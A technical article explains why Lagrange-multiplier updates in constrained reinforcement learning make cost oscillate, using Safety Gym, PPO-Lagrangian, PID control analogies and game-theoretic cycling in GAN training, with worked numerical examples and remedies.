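# Multiplier oscillation, constraint overshoot and damped Lagrangian updates in reinforcement learning

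## The multiplier and what it does during training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which must stay at or below a limit. Many algorithms multiply cost by a weight, subtract the result from reward, and adjust the weight while the agent learns. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Its usual update rule adds up past violations of the limit, so it responds late and cost often swings above and below the limit during training. The remedies come mostly from control engineering and the mathematics of two-player games.

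### A robot, a goal and a limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks with 18 benchmark environments in which a robot must do a job in a cluttered arena without touching the clutter. In its Goal task, the robot drives to a marked circle, and a new circle appears elsewhere when it arrives. Other circles on the floor are hazards, which the robot can drive through and which often lie on the direct route. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues limited the total cost to 25 per episode, which allows the robot to be in a hazard 2.5% of the time.

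*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the suite's discontinued interface to the physics simulator and added camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks and more robots.

The mathematical form of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another, a reward function, a cost function and a limit d. (A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit and its own multiplier; one is enough here.) A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network with parameters θ computes these probabilities. Two numbers then summarize a policy, its expected return J and its expected cost J_C:

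J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. When episodes have a fixed length, experimenters often drop the discount and count unsafe steps. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) does this for the cost constraint. The task is to maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

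The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a robot that spends no steps in hazards in half of its episodes and 50 steps in the other half has an expected cost of 25 and satisfies the constraint.

### The multiplier as a price on cost

A Lagrangian method folds the constraint into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multiplier to lower it. If cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L, while if cost is below the limit, decreasing λ lowers L. Both stop changing at a point where no change to the policy raises L and no change to λ lowers it. There, cost either equals the limit or is below it with λ at zero.

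The term λd does not depend on the policy, so the policy is trained to maximize J − λJ_C, the reward minus λ for each unit of cost. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns the robot 3 more units of reward than a detour but adds 4 steps with one unit of cost each. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2 units and the shortcut is better, while at λ = 1 it is 4 and the detour is better. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, reckless driving may be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

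In theory, the multiplier could be fixed before training, since there is a value λ* at which maximizing J − λ*J_C also solves the constrained problem. But Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the penalty that matches a desired level of safety, and the designer learns whether a guess was right only after training. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. λ* also depends on the arbitrary units of the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies λ* by ten.

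In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 constant multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Searching for the best value this way requires many complete training runs for every new task, which is the practical reason to adjust λ during a single run.

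### Dual ascent

The standard adjustment follows from the Lagrangian. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small step that lowers L moves λ in the direction of the violation, J_C − d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how strongly λ responds. Textbooks usually write constrained problems as minimizations, where the multiplier is updated to increase the objective, so the method is called dual ascent. Taking the maximum with zero is a projection that keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for incurring cost.

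Suppose η = 0.01, the limit is 25 and the multiplier λ starts at zero. If the first batch of episodes has an average cost of 60, the violation is 35 and λ rises to 0.35. A second batch with a cost of 45 raises it to 0.55. If the third batch has a cost of exactly 25, the violation is zero and λ stays at 0.55. λ falls only when the cost is below the limit, so a fourth batch with a cost of 15 lowers it to 0.45. Between projections, λ is the running total of all violations so far, multiplied by η.

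That total lets the method reach a suitable λ that isn't known in advance, but the result depends on where λ starts and how fast it changes. The *Lagrangian Methods* tutorial for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, warns that a large initial value or step size may leave the agent with little reward, while a small one may leave it violating the constraint. It also lists overshoot among the method's known problems.

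### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues combined this rule with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps and discourages large changes in any single update. The result, PPO-Lagrangian, is the usual baseline in the field. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) included it in *OmniSafe*, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms that they wrote after OpenAI had stopped maintaining its own code.

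First, the current policy acts in the environment for a fixed number of steps while the program records states, actions, rewards and costs. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes, for their two simpler robots.

The program then estimates J_C by averaging the total cost of recent episodes. In the base training loop of OmniSafe (2023), the average covers the last 50 episodes. In the library's tutorial example, each iteration has 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the window also includes episodes from the two previous policies. The estimate is less noisy than one from the newest episodes alone, but partly out of date.

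OmniSafe implements λ as a trainable parameter with the loss −λ(J_C − d). Each update takes one optimizer step, then sets λ to zero if it is negative. With plain gradient descent, this is the dual ascent rule. The user can also set an upper bound on λ.

The program then updates the critics and the policy on a series of small random batches of the recorded data. A critic is a neural network that predicts how much reward or cost will follow from a given state. The program uses these predictions to calculate an action's advantage, which is how much more reward (or cost) it led to than the policy's average behaviour in that state. PPO-Lagrangian keeps one critic for reward and another for cost. Some earlier methods trained a single critic on the combined signal, but Stooke and colleagues chose separate ones because λ may change rapidly, and every change would alter what a combined critic has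 to predict.

On each batch, the program updates the reward critic, then the cost critic, then the policy. The policy update makes actions with a high combined advantage more likely and those with a low one less likely. The program goes through the data several times, but by default it stops early if the policy has moved too far from the one that collected the episodes. It then starts the next iteration with new episodes.

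Accounts of the method differ on when to update λ. The tutorial's text puts the update after the policy updates, but OmniSafe's code and the algorithm published by Stooke and colleagues put it before them. Updating λ first lets a measured violation affect the policy in the same iteration rather than the next.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

The policy update contains one further step. The combined advantage is

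(A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ)

where A_R is the advantage for reward and A_C the advantage for cost. Without the division, the cost part of the gradient would grow in proportion to λ, and Stooke and colleagues note that a large multiplier could then change the network's parameters so much in one update as to destabilize learning. The division turns the two coefficients into weights that add up to 1. At λ = 0 the policy learns from reward alone. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. For any given λ the best policy stays the same, since the division only multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant.

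Dividing the objective by 1 + λ changes how training responds to λ. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 moves half of the total weight from reward to cost, while raising it from 9 to 10 moves less than one hundredth. When λ is very large, the reward has almost no weight, so the agent makes little progress on its task until λ falls.

### Why the policies along the way matter

PPO-Lagrangian's final policies work reasonably well. Across the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that its average violation at the end of training was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's. Its return was 24% of unconstrained PPO's, so it gave up considerable reward for safety. They ran each environment with three random seeds and tuned the algorithms by hand, and they caution against reading the numbers as the best each method could do.

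Final policies are only part of the matter, however. Every policy in the loop acts in the environment, because its episodes supply the data for the next update. In a simulator a bad episode harms nobody. OpenAI's announcement describes the other case, a factory robot that learns to assemble parts and at the start of its training flails about at random, possibly next to people. Wear on the robot itself is a more mundane reason to limit cost while learning is still under way. Stooke and colleagues therefore state the problem more strictly than the ordinary CMDP does. They ask for the highest return at iteration k, subject to

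J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every m = 0, 1, …, k

so that the first policy has to respect the limit just as the last one does.

Training without any violations is an ideal, because an agent that starts out knowing nothing about hazards will usually enter some. Ray and colleagues observe that standard algorithms that neither store old experience nor build a model of their environment must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. The realistic aim is to keep violations few, small and short, and convergence proofs offer limited help with this. According to Stooke and colleagues, the proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Some guarantees also cover only the average over training, not the final policy.

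### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Keeping a measured quantity near a target while something else pushes it away is the subject of control engineering, and the most common tool there is the PID controller. Åström and Hägglund (2019) put the number of such control loops installed each year in the billions, as an educated guess. The letters stand for three terms, which the controller adds together:

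output = K_P × (current error) + K_I × (sum of past errors) + K_D × (rate of change of the error)

The coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains. Cruise control shows what each term contributes. The driver sets 100 km/h, and the car reaches a hill and starts to slow. The error is the difference between the set speed and the actual speed.

The proportional term opens the throttle in proportion to the current gap. It responds immediately, but on a long climb it leaves the car slightly too slow, because without a gap there would be no extra throttle. The integral term adds up the gap over time and keeps opening the throttle until the gap is gone. Its sum is still large at the top of the hill, so the car exceeds 100 km/h and stays too fast until errors in the opposite direction cancel the sum. The derivative term depends on how quickly the gap is growing, so it opens the throttle as soon as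 the speed starts to drop, before the gap is large. In effect, it extrapolates the current trend slightly ahead.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the measured quantity is cost, the target is the limit d, and the controller's output is λ. A higher λ pushes the policy toward lower cost. Stooke and colleagues observed that dual ascent, which only adds up violations, is integral control with K_P and K_D set to zero.

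## Why gradient ascent on the multiplier makes cost oscillate

Integral control overshoots because the accumulated error remains after the problem that caused it is gone. In dual ascent, the accumulated error is the multiplier λ, which is still high when the cost falls back to its limit.

### A running total of violations

Write vₖ for the violation at iteration k. As long as λ stays above zero, the running total is

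λₖ = λ₀ + η (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₖ₋₁)

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the multiplier update with the step size η as the integral gain K_I.

Suppose the correct multiplier λ* is 1, λ starts at zero and η is 0.02. Then λ cannot reach 1 until the violations add up to 1/0.02 = 50. That could take 50 iterations at 1 above the limit or 5 iterations at 10 above it. Since λ rises only while cost is above the limit, cost is still above it when λ reaches 1. The total therefore keeps growing beyond 50, and λ rises beyond 1.

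Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting cycle in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. Training ignores the constraint while λ is too small and enforces it beyond the prescribed level while λ is too large.

### A worked example

Let the limit be 25. Training starts with a cost of 25 and λ = 0, and the correct multiplier is 1. In each iteration

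change in cost = 2 (1 − λ)

change in λ = 0.02 (cost − 25)

The first line is a crude stand-in for policy learning, and the second is dual ascent. At λ = 0 only reward matters, so cost rises by 2 per iteration as the robot learns to cut through hazards. At λ = 1 reward and penalty balance, and at λ = 2 cost falls by 2 per iteration.

If the iteration number t is treated as continuous, these two rules have an exact solution:

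cost = 25 + 10 sin(0.2t)

λ = 1 − cos(0.2t)

Cost swings between 15 and 35, and λ swings between 0 and 2. One cycle takes 2π/0.2, or about 31 iterations, and the swings never get smaller. The table shows one cycle a quarter at a time.

| Iteration | Cost | λ | Change in cost per iteration | Change in λ per iteration | Sum of violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
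| 8 | 35 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 50 |
| 16 | 25 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 24 | 15 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 50 |
| 31 | 25 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Cost peaks around iteration 8, when λ has only just reached its correct value. By iteration 16 cost is back at the limit, but λ is at its peak, and the excess penalty drives cost down to 15. The multiplier lags cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, because the update rule stops raising λ only when the violation is zero, so the peaks and troughs of λ fall where cost crosses the limit. Stooke and colleagues show the same 90-degree shift in a Safety Gym training run, with a four-legged robot on the Button task and a cost limit of 200, and call it characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

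Over a full cycle, cost averages 25 and λ averages 1. Both averages equal the optimal values, but half of the policies break the limit and the other half give up reward unnecessarily. A convergence guarantee that covers only the average over training allows this oscillation to continue forever. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this as one of their objections to such guarantees in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*.

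### What a larger step size changes

An obvious response to a late multiplier is to make it faster. In the example, this works on cost but not on λ:

| Step size η | Range of cost | Range of λ | Iterations per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 to 45 | 0 to 2 | 63 |
| 0.02 | 15 to 35 | 0 to 2 | 31 |
| 0.08 | 20 to 30 | 0 to 2 | 16 |

Quadrupling the step size halves both the cost swing and the period. The multiplier now reaches 1 after a total violation of only 12.5, so cost has less time to climb. The range of λ stays the same because it depends on the starting error. The multiplier starts 1 below its correct value and, without damping, rises to 1 above it. Stooke and colleagues found the same trend for cost when they varied the step size in real training runs.

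The result depends on where training starts, however. Had it started with the correct λ but with cost 10 above the limit, cost would swing between 15 and 35 at any of these step sizes, and a larger η would only widen the swing in λ. (With discrete steps the swings may also grow slowly, depending on whether the policy update uses the old λ or the new one.)

### Platt and Barr's oscillator

The example assumes that cost responds to λ in a particular way. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general form while looking for ways to impose constraints on neural networks. Their problem is to minimize f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x is the vector of parameters. In constrained reinforcement learning f is −J and g is the violation J_C − d, and the equation g = 0 applies as long as the limit is what holds the policy back. Gradient descent on x and gradient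 ascent on λ give two first-order equations:

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = ηg

Here ∇f and ∇g are the gradients of f and g. Platt and Barr left out the step size η, which Stooke and colleagues added.

To combine the two equations, differentiate the first with respect to time. As x moves, ∇f changes at the rate ∇²f dx/dt, where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how f curves. The product λ∇g changes for two reasons. The movement of x contributes λ∇²g dx/dt, and the movement of λ contributes (dλ/dt)∇g, which by the second equation equals ηg∇g. Collecting the terms gives

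d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + ηg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation also describes a weight on a spring moving through a fluid. The first term is inertia, which comes from λ. When the violation reaches zero, λ still holds its accumulated value and keeps pushing x past that point. Plain gradient descent has no inertia, because it stops wherever the gradient is zero. The middle term is friction, which contains the matrix A that Platt and Barr call the damping matrix. The last term is the spring force, which pulls x back toward g = 0 and grows with the violation.

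Whether the swings die out depends on A, because A determines how the system's energy changes. The energy is the sum of a kinetic part, ½|dx/dt|², and a part stored in the spring, ½ηg², and its rate of change is −(dx/dt)ᵀ A (dx/dt). If A is positive definite, meaning f + λg curves upward in every direction, the energy falls as long as x moves. Platt and Barr prove that the system then settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, if it stays bounded and within the region where A is positive definite. If A is zero, the energy is constant and the oscillation never ends. If A is negative along the direction of motion, each swing is larger than the last.

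Platt and Barr tested the method on a travelling salesman problem with a quadratic objective and piecewise linear constraints, which guarantee positive damping, and it converged. Their second task was to recover a grid with exactly one "on" entry in each row and column from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so it contributed no curvature, and the method oscillated without damping until they added a penalty on the squared violation.

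They also noticed that multiplying g by a constant, which doesn't change the solution, makes the oscillation faster and, beyond a certain point, convergence slower. The scale of g enters the spring term twice, through the violation and through its gradient. Changing the units of cost so that g doubles therefore has the same effect on the dynamics as quadrupling η.

Constrained reinforcement learning is close to the undamped case. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, and its Lagrangian has no curvature to damp the oscillation. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated walker had to keep its height below a limit, and within a single training run it alternated between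 walking normally and lying on the ground.

The objective does curve when the variables are a neural network's parameters instead of occupancy shares, but it may curve the wrong way. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, point out that even at a correct solution the Lagrangian may curve downward in directions that break the constraint, and that gradient descent-ascent cannot settle at such a solution.

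### When the swing dies out unaided

Friction enters the running example through one extra term:

change in cost = 2 (1 − λ) − h (cost − 25)

A positive h represents diminishing returns. The more hazards the robot already crosses, the less reward it gains from crossing another, so the upward pressure on cost weakens as cost rises. The violation v then obeys

d²v/dt² + h dv/dt + 0.04v = 0

and its behaviour depends on the two roots

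s = (−h ± √(h² − 0.16)) / 2

which are a special case of the eigenvalues that Sohrabi and colleagues calculate for a problem with one variable and one constraint. At h = 0 the roots are purely imaginary and the cycle repeats forever. Between 0 and 0.4 the roots have a negative real part, −h/2, and the swings shrink by a factor of e^(−h/2) per iteration. From 0.4 upward the roots are real, and cost returns to the limit without dipping below it.

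| Damping h | First peak of cost | First trough of cost | Size of each swing relative to the one a cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 32.1 | 21.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 28.7 | none | no further swings |

Even with h = 0.4 cost goes above the limit once, because λ still has to collect its total violation of 50.

The threshold of 0.4 equals 2√(2η), so a faster multiplier requires more friction. At η = 0.08, the swings disappear only once h reaches 0.8. A slow enough multiplier never oscillates, and with h = 0.1 the largest step size that avoids oscillation is 0.00125. At that step size, however, λ has to accumulate a total violation of 800, and cost climbs to almost 40 and stays above the limit while it does so. Convergence proofs that require a slowly changing multiplier avoid cycling through a similar trade-off.

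Designers can also add curvature deliberately. Ding and colleagues give the policy a bonus for randomness (entropy) and add a quadratic term in λ to the Lagrangian. They prove that the current policy and multiplier then converge to the solution of this slightly altered problem. The quadratic term subtracts a fraction of λ at each update. If the update in the undamped example becomes 0.02 (cost − 25 − λ), this subtraction provides the same damping as h = 0.02, but cost settles at 26 instead of 25.

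### What real training adds

The model so far has exact measurements, no delay and a fixed λ*. Real training has none of these.

Cost estimates are noisy because each comes from a limited number of episodes. If they are typically off by 5, each error shifts λ by about 0.1 at η = 0.02, and in an undamped system the effect of that shift never fades. Even if the example started at its resting point, with cost 25 and λ = 1, a hundred of these shifts would typically build up a swing of about 10 on either side of the limit. Noise also limits how large the step size can be, since at η = 0.5 the same error would move λ by 2.5 in a single iteration. In the extreme case, the multiplier would jump straight to its best value for the current policy. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this value is zero whenever cost is below the limit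 and the upper bound on λ whenever cost is above it, so the penalty would switch between zero and its maximum.

Delay acts as negative friction. In the example, each iteration of delay between a change in cost and its effect on λ cancels about 0.04 of h. Without friction, a delay of one iteration makes each swing almost twice as large as the one a cycle before. Averaging over old episodes introduces such a delay. In OmniSafe's tutorial setting, with a window of 50 episodes and 20 new ones per iteration, the costs in the window are on average 0.8 iterations old. The averaging makes the estimate less noisy but cancels about 0.03 of h, more than the weakest friction in the table above provides.

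Each iteration also optimizes the policy only partly. If training found the best policy for every new λ, cost would depend only on the current λ and the inertia would vanish. Stooke and colleagues note that with partial optimization, λ may drift away from λ* even if it starts there. But complete optimization would not solve the problem. If the shortcut earns 3 more units of reward and adds 4 units of cost, the best policy always takes it when λ is below 0.75 and never takes it when λ is above 0.75, so cost jumps between two levels as λ crosses the threshold. Meeting a limit between those levels requires a policy that takes the shortcut some of the time. Moskovitz and colleagues note more generally that some CMDPs have only random optimal policies, whereas for any fixed λ at least one deterministic policy is optimal.

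λ* also changes during training, because the reward the agent can gain by incurring more cost changes as it gets better at its task. If λ* rises steadily by 0.02 per iteration, λ can keep pace only if cost averages 1 unit above the limit, since λ rises only when cost exceeds the limit. A sudden change in λ* is worse. If a robot has settled at λ = 1 and then finds a higher-reward route that raises λ* to 2, λ is again 1 unit too low, and cost starts swinging between 15 and 35 again.

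### Where the linear model stops being reliable

The straight-line rules of the example are most accurate for small swings around λ*, because larger ones run into the floor at λ = 0. If the undamped example starts at a cost of 40, the long initial violation raises λ to 2.8 (a mild case of windup), and cost then falls to 7. On the way back, λ reaches zero while cost is only 10, and the projection holds λ there until cost has climbed to 25. This is the state in the first row of the cycle table, so the floor reduces any larger swing to the standard one. It also stops the growth that delay or negative friction would otherwise cause. The formula also ignores that cost can't be negative, and for η = 0.002 it predicts a low point of −7.

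The division by 1 + λ in PPO-Lagrangian also makes cost respond nonlinearly to λ. If cost changes at a rate proportional to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), it falls at λ = 2 only a third as fast as it rises at λ = 0. Violations then take longer to correct than to build up, and λ peaks at 2.5 instead of 2. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one iteration, so raising λ has even less additional effect when λ is already large.

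The 2 in the first rule corresponds to the squared length of the cost gradient in Platt and Barr's equations, which differs from policy to policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue in *CSPO* that this variation is itself a cause of oscillation, because a correction of ordinary size overshoots where cost changes steeply with the parameters and has little effect where cost is nearly flat. If the gradient doubles while λ* stays at 1, the 2 becomes 8, and cost in the example swings between 5 and 45 with a period of 16 iterations. A step size chosen in one phase of training may therefore be wrong in the next.

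The model also has only one multiplier, whereas some methods impose a limit in every state and train a second neural network to output a separate λ for each. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, report that ordinary dual ascent oscillates severely in this setting. The network generalizes between similar states, so an overshoot near a hazard also raises the penalty in nearby safe states, and later updates may erase penalties in states that are still dangerous.

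## The same cycling in two-player optimization and GAN training

Constrained reinforcement learning can be treated as a zero-sum game between two players. One sets the policy's parameters to raise the Lagrangian, and the other sets λ to lower it. A solution is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own variable.

Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) poses the same kind of problem. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images or other data, against a discriminator, which learns to tell the generated data from real data. GAN training was known to be unstable, and from 2017 on GAN researchers worked out much of the modern theory of cycling in games, almost thirty years after Platt and Barr's analysis of constraints. Moskovitz and colleagues applied that work to constrained reinforcement learning in 2023, noting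 that the field had not yet addressed whether the final policy converges.

### A game whose gradient points sideways

The simplest game that cycles is

min over x, max over y of xy

Suppose one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. The first player moves x in the direction −y, and the second moves y in the direction x, so their joint movement has the direction (−y, x). This is perpendicular to (x, y), the direction from the solution to the current point, because the dot product is −yx + xy = 0. In continuous time, the players therefore trace a circle around the solution.

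The undamped example of the previous section is this game in other units. If x is the violation divided by 10 and y is λ − 1, the two rules become

change in x = −0.2y

change in y = 0.2x

which are gradient steps on xy with a step size of 0.2 for both players.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, and the outcome depends on whether the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Suppose the players stand at (3, 4), at a distance of 5 from the solution. If both respond to the old values, the new point is

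x = 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2

y = 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6

and the distance has grown to √26, or 5.10. The same happens from every starting point, because the cross terms cancel:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each simultaneous step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.2 the distance grows by only 2% per step, but a cycle takes about 32 steps, so it grows by a factor of 1.87 per cycle. At η = 0.02 it still grows by 6% per cycle, and no positive step size stops the growth. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. The continuous path follows the circle, but a finite step follows the circle's tangent and ends outside it.

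Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) point out in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* that with geometric growth, the average over all steps also diverges. Guarantees for the average rely on bounded variables or shrinking step sizes.

With alternating steps, the second player uses the new x:

x = 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2

y = 4 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 4.44

The distance is now 4.96. Bailey and colleagues prove that alternating steps preserve a quantity similar to energy, which for this game is x² + y² − ηxy and equals 22.6 both before and after the step. For η below 2, the points with this value form an ellipse, so the distance here stays between 4.53 and 5.01 however long the game continues. Alternation removes the growth but leaves the cycling. Physicists call this scheme leapfrog integration and use it to simulate orbits and springs because it keeps their energy from drifting.

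In the cost example, alternating steps keep the swing between about 15 and 35. Without the floor at λ = 0, simultaneous steps would widen it to between 6 and 44 within one cycle.

PPO-Lagrangian alternates when it updates λ before the policy, as the code in OmniSafe does. The reverse order, given in the library's tutorial text, is equivalent to simultaneous steps if λ is still updated from episodes collected before the policy update, because each player's update then uses the other's old value. Averaging cost over old episodes has a similar effect, and in the tutorial's setting the delay brings back growth of about 65% per cycle in the undamped example.

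Sohrabi and colleagues observe that alternating updates require no extra computation in a Lagrangian game. In most games, the program has to evaluate the objective again after the first player moves. A Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the program can evaluate reward and cost once and combine their gradients using the new λ.

### Attraction and rotation

Most games combine the sideways motion of xy with some movement toward or away from the solution. To separate the two, let v be the combined direction in which the players move, and let M be its Jacobian at the solution, the matrix that records how each component of v changes with each variable. A small displacement u from the solution then changes at the rate Mu. Every square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

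M = S + R, where S = ½(M + Mᵀ) and R = ½(M − Mᵀ)

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) bases its analysis on this split. The squared distance |u|² changes at the rate 2uᵀMu. Because uᵀRu is always zero, only S changes the players' distance from the solution, while R turns them around it. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game a potential game if R is zero everywhere and a Hamiltonian game if S is zero everywhere. In a potential game, the players are in effect descending one shared function, and ordinary gradient descent works. Hamiltonian games, such as xy, are named after the equations of motion for a system that conserves energy.

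Whether the players eventually arrive depends on the eigenvalues of M, which have the form a ± bi when there is rotation. The real part a is the rate of growth, or of decay if negative, and b is the speed of rotation. For the cost example with friction h,

M = [ −h  −0.2 ; 0.2  0 ]

and its eigenvalues are the roots (−h ± √(h² − 0.16))/2 from the previous section. S contains only −h, so friction acts on cost and never directly on λ. Both still settle, because the rotation keeps turning errors in λ into errors in cost, where friction reduces them.

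GANs may have the same structure as a Lagrangian. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) derives a Jacobian at equilibrium in which the generator's block is zero, just as the λ block is zero in the Jacobian for a Lagrangian, so the discriminator has to supply all the damping.

For simultaneous steps of finite size, a negative real part is not enough. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, show that the step size must satisfy

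η < 2|a| / (a² + b²)

for every eigenvalue. When a is zero no step size works, and when b is much larger than a the limit becomes very small. A test by Balduzzi and colleagues illustrates this with a weak attraction and a strong rotation. One player minimized ½x² + 10xy and the other minimized ½y² − 10xy, which gives eigenvalues of −1 ± 10i and a limit of about 0.02. At a step size of 0.01 gradient descent converged extremely slowly, at 0.032 it diverged slowly, and at 0.1 it diverged rapidly. Without the rotation, any step size below 2 would have converged.

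### Consensus optimization

Mescheder and colleagues used this theory to explain why GAN training failed. They trained a small GAN on points drawn from eight narrow clusters arranged in a circle. When both networks updated simultaneously, the generator jumped from cluster to cluster for 20,000 steps and never covered all eight. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues of the Jacobian lay very close to the imaginary axis, so the updates mostly rotated around the equilibrium.

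Their remedy, consensus optimization, gives both players an additional penalty of γ times ½|v|², which is zero only where both players' gradients are zero. In the game xy this penalty equals ½γ(x² + y²). Its gradient points directly away from the solution, so reducing the penalty moves the players toward it. With γ = 1 and η = 0.2, a simultaneous step from (3, 4) leads to (1.6, 3.8), which reduces the distance to the solution from 5 to 4.12. For a Lagrangian, |v|² contains the squared violation, since the violation is the gradient for λ. Consensus optimization therefore includes the quadratic penalty that Platt and Barr used to damp their oscillator.

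With γ = 10, the generator converged smoothly to all eight clusters. Mescheder and colleagues then trained image generators on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and celebrity portraits from CelebA. Training succeeded even without batch normalization, a common stabilizing component. On CIFAR-10, the losses stayed almost constant, while those of a comparison GAN with alternating steps and batch normalization fluctuated strongly. The final inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, was only slightly better. The advantage was larger with four convolutional layers instead of three.

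Consensus optimization had weaknesses that matter for any nonconvex problem. Its convergence proof is local, it became less stable in deeper networks, and a large γ may stabilize points that are not solutions. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) repeats the warning about large γ. Balduzzi and colleagues give a simple case in which both players minimize −½κ(x² + y²), an upside-down bowl. The players should move away from the top, but if γ exceeds 1/κ, consensus optimization moves them to the top, which is the worst possible point for both.

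### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues avoided this failure by correcting only for rotation. Their symplectic gradient adjustment replaces v with

v + cRv

where c is a weight. In the game xy, Rv is (−x, −y), which points directly at the solution. On the upside-down bowl R is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing and the players leave the top as they should. Near an unstable point with strong rotation a positive c may still attract the players, and the algorithm therefore includes a test that chooses the sign of c. The adjustment needs second derivatives of the losses, at a cost equal to about two more backward passes through the networks.

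In the test with eigenvalues of −1 ± 10i, the adjusted method converged faster than gradient descent at a step size of 0.01 and also converged at 0.032. On a bilinear game it worked over a wider range of step sizes than optimistic updates, although those were faster at their best setting. The GAN experiment used 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid and networks with six layers of 384 units. Under simultaneous gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later hopped between them, which Balduzzi and colleagues liken to the cycles in simple games. With the adjustment it learned all 16, and did so slightly faster when the sign of c was chosen. The benefit of separating out the rotation is protection against false solutions, but consensus optimization performed about as well, so the experiment does not show that the separation helps in practice.

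### Alternating steps with negative momentum

Gidel and colleagues looked for a remedy that doesn't require second derivatives. They had noticed that successive GAN papers used less and less momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous change to each new step. Momentum speeds up ordinary minimization, but in a game it adds to the outward drift. A negative β subtracts part of the previous change and acts like friction.

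For bilinear games, they prove that simultaneous steps diverge with zero momentum, positive momentum, or the mildly negative values their theorem covers. Alternating steps without momentum stay bounded but never converge. When one player uses momentum β = −0.5 and the other uses none, alternating steps converge, but slowly. In the game xy with η = 0.2, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per step.

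They also show that the long-run behaviour depends only on the product of the two players' step sizes. In the undamped cost example, multiplying the policy's step size by four and dividing λ's by four would leave the growth or decay per step unchanged.

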